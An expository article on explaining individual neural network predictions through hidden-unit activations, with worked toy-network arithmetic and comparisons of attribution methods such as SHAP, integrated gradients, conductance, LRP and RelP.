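# Explaining a single neural network prediction from its hidden-unit activations

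## Hidden units and the explanation of one prediction

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The input units hold the raw data and the output units hold the answer. The units in between are called hidden units, and each holds one number, its activation, for any given input. In an introductory article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, explains that connections determine which units can influence which, weights specify how strongly, and each hidden unit's activity depends on the inputs and the weights on the connections to it. Once training has fixed the weights, anyone with a copy of the network can run an input through it and read every activation.

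When a network labels a photograph "wolf", an explanation that starts from its hidden-unit activations should identify the units that produced the label, state what they represent, and trace how they became active. Someone who suspects that the label was based on snow in the background rather than the animal could use this explanation to check.

Networks have hidden units because some tasks can't be solved by weighting the inputs directly. The classic example is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each input on its own must raise the output, yet both together must leave it low, and no weighted sum of the two does that. The chapter *Learning Internal Representations* notes that a third input, equal to 1 only when the first two are both 1, would solve this. The sum x1 + x2 − 2·x3 then gives the right answer in all four cases.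 A hidden unit can supply the third input. Networks learn such units in training without a programmer specifying them, and so create, in the chapter's words, "their own internal representations of the input patterns", which people then have to work out how to interpret.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Consider a network with three inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. It then applies the ReLU function (for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The whole network is four lines long:

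- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(2·x2 + x3 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1)
- output = 3·h1 + 0.25·h2 − h3 − 0.5

On the input (2, 1, 3) the computation, or forward pass, runs as follows.

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Activation | Weight to the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 2·1 + 3 − 1 = 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| h3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The three products add up to 3, and the output's bias of −0.5 brings the result to 2.5. In a classifier, this number would be a logit, the score a possible answer gets before the program turns scores into probabilities. With several possible answers, each has its own logit, and the usual conversion (softmax) raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For a single yes-or-no answer, the formula is 1/(1 + e^−logit), which converts 2.5 to a probability of about 0.92.

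Even here, the activations alone would mislead a reader. Unit h2 has by far the largest activation, but h1 adds three times as much to the output because its outgoing weight is twelve times as large. A unit's contribution is the signed amount of the output that a method assigns to it relative to some baseline, and it has to account for both the activation and the outgoing weight.

### One case and the whole model

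While all three weighted sums are positive, ReLU changes nothing and the small network collapses into one formula:

output = 4·x1 − 2.5·x2 − 0.75·x3 − 0.75

Raising x2 lowers the output. Now swap the first two inputs, so that the network receives (1, 2, 3). The sum x1 − x2 is −1, so h1 drops to zero. The activation of h2 rises to 6, that of h3 to 2, and the output falls to −1. With h1 out of play a different formula holds:

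output = x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.75·x3 − 0.75

Here raising x2 raises the output, so whether x2 counts for or against the answer depends on the case. Three ReLU units can be on or off in at most eight combinations, which is few enough to list in a table. A network with n units can have at most 2^n combinations, which is too many to list for a network of useful size.

A case-level explanation accounts for one output on one input, while a model-level explanation describes how the network, or part of it, behaves in general. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) is a model-level study. Its method, network dissection, names the hidden units of image networks by comparing where each unit is active, over a large collection of images, with where known objects appear. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every location of an image, such a "unit"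 is usually a whole channel, a map of responses from one set of weights. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the method found units that matched a wide variety of objects. The researchers also switched units on and off to test the units' effects. In a second network, which generates images, a user could alter the trees and doors in a picture by setting units directly.

Suppose that dissection has identified a tree unit. This does not show whether the unit influenced the network's classification of a particular photograph as a park. The unit may have been inactive, or active but outweighed by other units. Explaining that classification therefore requires checking what the unit did in that case. But the label "tree unit" comes from a study of many other images, so an explanation that uses it can only be as reliable as that model-level study.

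Several widely used methods explain a single prediction without examining the network's hidden units. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of a photograph, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The fitted weights are the explanation. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and treats parts of the input as the players. Each part's score is the average change in output when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts. Values from background data stand in for parts not yet added.

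LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, so they work on a model that a company keeps behind a web service. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. In the small network, we can replace h1 with a unit g = ReLU(x2 − x1), and the term 3·h1 with 3·(x1 − x2) + 3·g, which lets the output also draw on the inputs directly. The old and new terms are equal for every input, so LIME and SHAP, run on the same samples, must return the same explanation for both networks. Yet on (2, 1, 3) the activation of h1 is 1 and that of g is 0. An input-output method may well be enough for a person who only wants to know which inputs mattered, but this difference in activations matters to anyone who wants to repair the network or know how it reached its answer.

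### What happens inside a transformer

The language models behind chatbots are transformers, and much recent work on explaining single predictions is about them. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token's position. Each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back, so whatever a layer adds remains there for every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

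Each layer adds to the stream twice. With r for the stream at one position, and in the most common design:

- after attention: r′ = r + attention output
- after the MLP: r″ = r′ + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At a given position, a head scores that position and the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the information it reads from those positions. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "France" and carry information about the country forward.

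The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and closely resembles the small network above. It takes weighted sums of the residual stream, passes them through a non-linear function, and uses a second set of weights to turn the resulting activations into a vector that is added to the stream. The non-linear function was originally ReLU, but newer models mostly use smoother variants, some of which multiply two weighted sums together. The activations in the middle of the MLP belong to the transformer's neurons, the hidden units built into the network. A neuron uses the same weights at every token position but has a separate activation at each one, so saying that a neuron "was active" on a sentence is incomplete without the token position.

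After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the residual stream at the last position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If the prediction is correct, "Paris" has the highest logit. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A one-paragraph answer therefore takes a hundred or more predictions, each with its own activations.

A normalization step rescales the stream before it enters attention, the MLP or the final weights. The effect of any single addition therefore depends on everything else in the stream at that point, which further complicates any attempt to divide up the result.

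### Why full access leaves a network opaque

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability researchers have studied, is tiny by current standards, but it has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. A ten-token prompt produces 368,640 neuron activations before the eleventh token appears. A printout of these activations and the weights would accurately record what the MLPs did, but it would be useless to a person asking why the model chose one word over another.

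The length of the list is the lesser problem, because a computer can sort it and keep the ten neurons that mattered most. A line in the shortened list might read "layer 9, neuron 1204, activation 3.1". This gives the reader the strength of the activation but not what the neuron responds to. In the small network, h1 was easy to interpret because it compared two inputs. A neuron in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small takes a weighted sum of 768 numbers from the residual stream, and each of those is a sum of what all the earlier layers have added. The neuron's weights mean little without an account of the units before it, and the same is true of those units' weights.

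Researchers can also try to name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) reviewed such attempts on image networks and judged that units with a clear meaning seem to be the exception. One unit in its survey was active for cats, foxes and cars, and others had no discernible meaning. This is compatible with network dissection's finding of many object detectors. Those detectors can still be a minority of units, and a unit that matches "tree" better than any other concept tested may also be active for things that are not trees. Mixed units are the greater problem for explaining a single prediction. If the unit for cats, foxes and cars is active on a photograph of a street, a reader cannot tell from its general description which of the three it was responding to. One response is to use learned features, which come from training a second model to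 re-express the activations in more readable units.

### Two early attempts

People were asking for explanations of individual network decisions well before networks were large. Expert systems in the 1980s gave advice by applying IF-THEN rules that engineers had laboriously drawn out of human specialists. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, replaced the rules with a network trained on examples. The system, MACIE, stored the network as a matrix of integers and held no rules, but it could justify a conclusion by printing an IF-THEN rule.

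The patent that followed, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples* (Gallant, 1988), shows the arithmetic that makes this possible, using a fictional disease called "inflamed plethorus". A fact counts as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. The disease has a weight of 2 for a moderate fever, −2 for being overweight and 2 for a high white cell count. A patient has the fever and is not overweight, but their white cell count is unknown. The known facts give 2·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 4. The missing fact can shift the sum by at most 2, so the sum will stay positive and the diagnosis is already certain. In general, a conclusion is final once the absolute value of the known sum exceeds the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown facts.

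The diagnosis for this patient can be explained by a rule: IF moderate fever AND not overweight THEN inflamed plethorus. Nobody wrote this rule, and it is strictly true of the network. A prediction can have more than one such rule. If the white cell count had also been known and high, any two of the three facts would have been enough for the diagnosis, giving it three equally correct justifications.

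Gallant's main test problem, an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses, shows why a user would want an individual prediction explained. The trained network would report a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings fitted one. An operator who saw two normal gauges would have good reason to ask why. But this network had no hidden units, so a single weight connected each named gauge to each diagnosis.

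At about the same time, R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski were training networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock, which they described in their 1988 paper *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*. According to the data set's documentation, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, there were 208 echoes, each a list of 60 numbers giving the energy in successive frequency bands. In experiments that balanced target angles between the training and test data, a network with no hidden units classified 73.1% of unfamiliar echoes correctly, and one with 12 hidden units classified 90.4% correctly. Three trained human listeners scored between 88% and 97%, possibly helped by information in the raw sound that the 60 numbers leave out.

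Gallant's method could have explained the network without hidden units band by band. It could not explain the better network this way because that network's weights led into twelve unlabeled hidden units, and someone had to study those units to find out which properties of an echo they had learned to encode.

In the 1990s, Alexander and Mozer wrote that the question of why a trained network makes a given decision already had a long history. They extracted rules one unit at a time by turning each unit's weights into a symbolic description. For h1 in the small network, the rule would be "active when x1 is greater than x2". That is a good explanation for a person who knows what x1 and x2 are. In a photograph, x1 and x2 might be the brightness of two pixels, and deep inside a transformer they would be sums of the outputs of other units, which also need explaining.

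## Choosing the output to explain and the comparison to make

The small network has a single output, so that is the number to explain. A language model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, so a person who wants to know why it answered "Paris" first has to choose which number to explain. They also have to choose something to compare it with, because a unit raises or lowers an output only relative to some alternative. Either choice can change which units look important, and can even reverse whether a unit counts for or against the answer.

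### The number to explain

For the prompt "The capital of France is", four common choices answer four different questions:

| Quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | What raised the score of "Paris"? |
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" | Why "Paris" rather than "Rome"? |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | Why "Paris" rather than any other token? |
| Sum of the five highest logits | What raised the scores of the leading candidates? |

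A single logit is the simplest choice, but it has no natural zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 1 to every logit would not change the output probabilities. A unit that raises every logit equally therefore gets credit for "Paris" without making it more likely.

Subtracting a second token's logit from the target's cancels any contribution the two share. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) brought contrastive explanation to language models, to explain why a model predicts a target token instead of another token, called the foil. The choice of foil affects which units the explanation identifies. A unit that adds 2 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome" contributes nothing to their difference, though it may be the reason the model predicted a city. Comparing "Paris" with "a", which might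 begin "a large city", could reveal that unit.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses logit differences to study model mistakes. In one case, a user asks Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model follows "In the land of thy golden halls" with a comma. Many factors make a comma likely there, mostly ordinary grammar. Explaining the logit of the comma minus the logit of "and" narrows the question to why the model broke the rule when it had an acceptable alternative.

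Good foils can be hard to find. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the foil for the wrong token put the answer back on a correct course. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so the model gave the wrong token more than e ≈ 2.7 times the foil's probability. They found such pairs for 40.7% of failures on a mathematics benchmark, but for only 17% to 21% on three others. A looser rule would admit more cases, though some mistakes have several plausible corrections and others have no single-token correction.

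Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. A transformer builds its logits by addition, so a component can add a fixed amount to the logit difference more easily than to a probability. They mainly warn that the difference also grows when the foil's logit falls, so an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can appear to support the right answer. They advise checking each logit separately.

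The log-probability of "Paris" is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. It compares "Paris" with every alternative at once, so it can't distinguish a unit that raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" from one that raises the logits of city names in general. It also levels off as the probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, raising the logit of "Paris" by 1 raises the log-probability by only about 0.006, so a unit can look unimportant merely because other units have already made "Paris" nearly certain.

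Measuring effects on plain probability further distorts the units' relative importance. In the small network, removing h1's product of 3 from the logit of 2.5 would cut the probability from 0.92 to 0.38, while removing h2's product of 1 would cut it to 0.82. By this measure, h1 matters about five times as much as h2, instead of three times.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability and logit difference gave different results in GPT-2 XL. The experiments tested an earlier hypothesis that the model processes a fact at the last token of its subject, by replacing MLP outputs at each token position and measuring the effect on the answer. The ratio expressing how strongly the effects favoured the last subject token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference, so probability alone would have suggested much stronger support for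 the hypothesis.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. Probabilities show how a token compares with the rest of the vocabulary, and they allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales. Logits can reveal that a component pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability is already so close to zero that the drop may not be visible.

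Summing the top few logits is useful when the person has no specific alternative output in mind for comparison. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and explained the sum of its five highest logits. They kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. However, the sum hides differences between the candidates. If "Austin" and "Dallas" were both in the top five, a neuron that raised one logit by 2 and lowered the other by 2 would score zero.

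All four quantities concern one token. For longer answers, *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a fixed span of the response by its log-probability, masks chosen tokens in the prompt, and divides the resulting change in score among those tokens. The span can be the final answer alone or the entire response, including the model's written reasoning. If it is the entire response, the prediction to explain is the reasoning as well as the answer.

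### The alternative to compare it with

The simplest measure of a hidden unit's contribution multiplies its activation by its weight to the output. The products 3, 1 and −1 in the small network are contributions of this kind. They already have a baseline, although nobody had to choose it, because they compare each activation with zero. The general formula is:

contribution = (activation − baseline activation) × outgoing weight

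Suppose the three units average 0.8, 1 and 1 over a collection of typical inputs. The baseline can be either those averages or the activations on one other input, such as (1, 2, 3), where the units took the values 0, 6 and 2.

| Baseline | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum | Output at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Average activations | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
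| Activations on (1, 2, 3) | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −1 |

In every row, the contributions add up to the output, 2.5, minus the output at the baseline. All three rows have this summation property, so we can't use it to choose among them.

When activations are compared with zero, h1 contributes the most. When they are compared with their averages, h2 contributes more than h1, because an activation of 1 is nearly normal for h1 and an activation of 4 is far above normal for h2. The sign of h3's contribution also depends on the comparison. Its outgoing weight is negative, so its contribution is negative when the comparison is with zero. Its contribution is zero when the comparison is with the averages, because its activation is exactly average, and positive when the comparison is with the input (1, 2, 3), because h3 is less active than on that input.

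Zero is a natural baseline for a ReLU unit, since it means the unit is off. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that zero has no special meaning for activations in general, and they consider an average slightly more principled. They most favour comparing the input with a second one that differs from it in one respect. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out the components that deal with the particular person, but not those that respond to political leaders in general or would favour any country's name.

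To explain subject-verb agreement for the input "The parents", Arora and colleagues used the activations on "The parent" as the baseline and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the target. This left only the change from singular to plural to explain. Ordinary text rarely has a matching input like this, and they used a baseline of zero for inputs without one.

Methods that assign contributions to a network's inputs also require a choice of baseline. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, found that changing the baseline could significantly alter the results on tabular data, and that researchers often used zeros anyway. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the main families of methods and concluded that none is free of assumptions. On their account, a list of contributions can't be fully interpreted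 without its baseline.

Even with a sensible baseline, a unit with a large product may not have determined the output. Knittel, Lalama and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets*, describe an output that should peak when the input is 0.5. A network can produce this peak with one unit whose activation rises with the input and a second, negatively weighted unit that cancels the first above 0.5. At an input of 1, the first unit is highly active and its product is large, but the output is low. The researchers therefore count an active unit as contributing only if its product is large compared with those of the other positively weighted units and the prediction is high.

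### One house price, two explanations

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) presents NNexplainer, which follows each input value through the hidden units to the output. The algorithm divides each unit's activation by the weighted sum that produced it, a quotient Oh calls the transformation rate. It then works forward one layer at a time, multiplying each input's share by the connection weight and the receiving unit's transformation rate, and adding up the shares that arrive by different routes.

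Oh's worked example has inputs of 6, 6 and 10 and two ReLU units:

- The first unit receives 0.1·6 − 0.2·6 + 0.4·10 = 3.4. The sum is positive, so the rate is 1.
- The second receives 0.2·6 + 0.1·6 − 0.3·10 = −1.2. The sum is negative, so the rate is 0 and nothing passes through.

The first unit's weight to the output is 0.4. The three inputs therefore contribute 0.4·0.6 = 0.24, 0.4·(−1.2) = −0.48 and 0.4·4 = 1.6, which add up to the output of 1.36.

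For ReLU, the transformation rate is 1 above zero and 0 below it, and this is also the slope of the function. Multiplying weights and slopes along each route and adding up the routes is how the chain rule of calculus finds a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. NNexplainer's result for a ReLU network is therefore

contribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂output/∂xᵢ

or input times gradient. This measure was not new. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had shown that layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output backward through the layers, reduces to the same product when the activation functions are piecewise linear. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, then rewrote that method using the ratio of each unit's output to its input, which is Oh's transformation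 rate under another name.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) states as a proposition that the products of each input and its gradient add up to the full output only if the network has no biases. The small network has biases. On (2, 1, 3) its gradient is (4, −2.5, −0.75), so the inputs contribute 8, −2.5 and −2.25. These add up to 3.25, and the biases contribute −0.75, which gives the output of 2.5.

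Oh's main test used the Boston housing data, in which a network predicts house prices in thousands of dollars from thirteen variables. For one case, the network predicted 29.06. NNexplainer assigned +71.67 to the average number of rooms (6.849) and −8.56 to lstat (7.53), the percentage of residents whom the data set classes as "lower status". Oh ran SHAP on the same input, and it assigned lstat +2.14 relative to an average of 23.177, so lstat raises the predicted price under SHAP but lowers it under NNexplainer.

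Both can be right because they divide different amounts. NNexplainer's thirteen contributions add up to 29.06, so its baseline is a price of zero. SHAP's contributions divide the 5.88 by which the prediction exceeds the average. If a formula takes 1 off the price for each point of lstat, then a house with 8 points is priced 8 lower than a house with zero points, but 5 higher than a house with an average lstat of 13. In the Boston data the average lstat is about 12.7, so 7.53 is low, and because lstat lowers prices, a low value raises the price relative to the average.

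*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose equations are known. They derived reference answers from the equations. Input times gradient has a built-in baseline, while SHAP lets the user pick one, so the two methods needed different reference answers.

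SHAP's comparison is more useful for a person who wants to know why this house costs more than most. A network without biases must output zero when all its inputs are zero, whatever the housing market is like. An all-zero input also seems a poor point of comparison, because Oh scaled the variables to run from 0 to 1, so it would combine the fewest rooms with the lowest crime rate, taxes and lstat.

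The positive contributions total about 93 and the negative ones about −64. The room variable alone contributes 71.67, more than twice the predicted price. Setting it to zero would not necessarily lower the prediction by that amount, because hidden units may switch on or off as it changes. In the small network, x1 contributes 8 by this method, but setting it to zero and rerunning the network lowers the output by only 5.

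### The claim that the network is "no longer a black box"

Oh concludes that with NNexplainer a neural network is "no longer a black box". The method does have practical advantages. It always returns the same numbers for a given network and input, whereas LIME and SHAP results can vary with the samples they draw, and its running time grows in proportion to the time the network takes to make the prediction.

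However, the ratio method depends heavily on the activation function. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), equals 0.5 when its input is zero. At an input of 0.01, the transformation rate (output divided by input) is therefore about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ratio method failed to give meaningful results in networks with sigmoid units. Oh avoided this problem in the housing network by using leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so the ratio still equals the slope.

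In another experiment, Oh trained a second network to imitate a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The network's predictions had a correlation of about 0.97 with the forest's. When Oh applied NNexplainer to this network for the same house, the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price. Oh takes this as a sign that forests and neural networks follow different rules. But NNexplainer analysed the imitating network, and a close match in predictions doesn't guarantee a match in slopes at a particular input, so more rooms may raise or lower the forest's own prediction.

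According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer asked for statistical evidence that NNexplainer was more stable than LIME and SHAP, and another asked for more in-depth tests of its accuracy. The reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper. Their requests were good ones, because a method can be repeatable and produce the correct total without being accurate. For example, a method that assigned the entire 29.06 to the crime rate would give the same, correct total every time.

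The strongest objection to Oh's claim is that the result leaves out the hidden units. Like LIME and SHAP, input times gradient can't distinguish the small network from the version with g in place of h1, and it returns 8, −2.5 and −2.25 for both. NNexplainer uses every hidden activation in its calculation but attributes the price only to the inputs. A user learns how much of the price to credit to rooms, but not which hidden units contributed to that amount or what else they respond to.

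## Measuring how much each hidden unit contributed

Every hidden unit in the small network connects directly to the output, so its contribution is its activation times its outgoing weight. A neuron in an early layer of GPT-2 small has no such weight and can affect the logit of "Paris" through thousands of later neurons, each of which responds non-linearly. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the total effect, and these can disagree even for a network with two hidden units.

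Suppose those units, a and b, both have an activation of 1, and that

output = min(1, a + b)

The output grows with a + b until it reaches 1, then stays there. A network can compute this with one more ReLU unit, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Either a or b alone would produce the full output of 1, so one of them is redundant. The baseline activation for both is zero, which gives an output of zero.

### Activation times gradient

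The gradient of the output with respect to a unit, with the rest of its layer held fixed, can take the place of the outgoing weight:

contribution = (activation − baseline activation) × ∂output/∂activation

For a unit that connects only to the output, the gradient is the outgoing weight, so this method gives the same result as the earlier formula. It needs only one forward pass to get all the activations and one backward pass, as in training, to get the gradients for every unit. Using a baseline from another prompt takes one more forward pass, and interpretability researchers call that version attribution patching.

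In the two-unit network, the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1. A small change in a or b has no effect on the output, so both gradients are zero, and so are both contributions. This problem, called saturation, leaves the entire output unexplained here.

Scores can also be too large. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, consider a unit that feeds into ReLU(y − 1). If its activation is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the unit's contribution comes to 1.1, eleven times the output. (Their own example puts the activation just below 1, where the gradient is in fact zero, but the objection holds just above it.)

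In a deep transformer, these errors can make the estimates practically useless. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one prompt into another and reruns the network to measure the effect. On 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

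Even an accurate gradient describes how the output would change, not how it reached its value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph that a network classified as a scooter. The gradients were large on the empty street because adding scooter-like shapes there would have raised the score, even though the street was not a reason for the label.

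### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for attributing an output to a network's inputs, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over all the points between the baseline and the actual values. To apply it to a hidden layer, we treat the layer's activations as if they were inputs. With h for the actual activations, h′ for the baseline ones and y for the output, the formula is

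contribution of unit j = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hⱼ dt, with the gradient taken at h′ + t·(h − h′)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the whole layer moves in a straight line from its baseline to its actual activations. In the two-unit network, a and b both equal t, so their sum is 2t. The gradient for each unit is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 from then on, so it averages 0.5 and each unit contributes 0.5. The two contributions add up to the output of 1, and integrated gradients has this property for any network.

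In practice, a program samples the path at a limited number of points, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Ten evenly spaced steps would give each unit 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the slope the software assigns to the corner at t = 0.5. The result also depends on which units move together. If a moved from 0 to 1 while b stayed at 1, the sum would never drop below the ceiling, and a would contribute nothing.

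A straight line through the hidden activations may also pass through combinations that no input would produce. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, changes the input instead, for instance from a black image to the photograph, and follows each unit's activation along the way:

conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dt) dt

At each step, a program multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, then adds up the products across all steps. The original formula tracked each input separately, and the first implementation scaled so poorly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images. Arora and colleagues credit the form described above, which takes less computation, to later work.

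Conductance and integrated gradients on the hidden activations differ when units switch on at different points along the path. Suppose a single input x rises from 0 to 1, with a = x and b = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output is a + b with a ceiling of 1. Both units end at 1, but b stays at 0 for the first half of the path. The sum reaches the ceiling at x = 2/3, when a is 2/3 and b is 1/3. These values are the units' conductances, so a gets more credit because it became active earlier. Integrated gradients, which follows a straight line through the activations, gives each unit 1/2.

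A common shortcut, IG-inputs, also varies the input, but it multiplies each unit's average gradient by the unit's total change. In this example the average gradient is 2/3 for both units, so each scores 2/3. The scores add up to 4/3, although the output is 1. Arora and colleagues describe the shortcut as a misspecified form of conductance that works reasonably well if units change at a steady rate.

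Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image network with 5,484 filters (channels), using 100 photographs. They had to remove an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the predicted label, and only three photographs needed more than ten removals. They also ranked the filters by average gradient, ignoring how much each activation had changed. Removing the top ten filters in that ranking changed the label of only five photographs.

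Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared each score with the drop in the label's logit after removing a single filter. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop, compared with 0.79 for conductance. They attribute this to the test, since removing filters one at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The two-unit network supports their explanation, because removing a single unit and taking the gradient both give zero there. Plain activation had a correlation of only 0.07, which is strong evidence against judging a unit's importance by how active it is.

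### Passing relevance backward

In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the output's value is its relevance, and each unit hands its own relevance down to the units that feed into it. Several rules exist for dividing it up. If zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j, one general rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

R stands for relevance, and the plus and minus signs mark positive and negative products. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if α − β = 1, but the user still has to choose which α and β to use within that constraint. For the input (2, 1, 3), the small network's products were 3, 1 and −1, and its output was 2.5.

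| Rule | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 0 | 2.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 gives sharp heatmaps and works well for a wide range of networks, though they acknowledge that no single rule suits every model and data set. A sharp heatmap is easier to read, but its sharpness is not evidence that h3 lowered the output by 2.5, when its actual product is −1.

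RelP, short for relevance patching, adapts LRP to transformers. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. A program can calculate this coefficient as an ordinary gradient, with four changes to the backward pass:

- **Normalization:** RelP freezes the factor that rescales the residual stream, treating it as a constant.
- **Attention:** It freezes the attention weights, so that each head just adds up information in fixed proportions.
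- **Activation functions:** Many newer ones multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP freezes the factor.
- **Products of two sums:** Where an MLP multiplies two weighted sums together, RelP halves the gradient. This is the half rule.

SiLU, an activation function common in recent models, illustrates the effect of freezing. It multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, so at z = 1 it returns 0.731. Its slope there is 0.928, so input times gradient would divide up 0.928 rather than the actual output of 0.731. If the sigmoid factor is frozen at 0.731, input times gradient divides up the correct amount.

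The half rule corrects double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a value of 3 enters a product twice, once multiplied by 4 and once by 5, so the result is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the true amount. Arora and colleagues prove that with the half rule, RelP has the summation property in models like Llama without any averaging along a path. Without the rule, a score would double each time its route passed through one of these MLPs.

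RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. In the GPT-2 Large test where attribution patching's correlation with the measured effects was 0.006, RelP's was 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Freezing the attention weights is a limitation, because a unit gets no credit for changing where a head attends. If a neuron helped the model answer "Paris" by making a later head attend to "France", RelP would miss that effect. Edin and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods that freeze attention weights.

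Another weakness of RelP is that its scores for the two-unit network depend on how the ceiling is computed. If the network computes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the ReLU unit is off, its frozen factor is zero, and RelP assigns nothing to a or b. The constant 1 gets credit for the whole output. But if a single component computed min(1, a + b), we could freeze its ratio of output to input at 1/2, and each unit would get 0.5. Integrated gradients would give each unit 0.5 in both cases, because the function is the same.

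### Removing units and sharing the credit

Ablation sets a unit to its baseline and reruns the network:

contribution = output − output with the unit at its baseline

Ablation measures the effect of actually changing a unit's activation, rather than extrapolating from a gradient. However, it requires a separate forward pass for each unit. Ablating each neuron at each position of a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small would take 368,640 forward passes.

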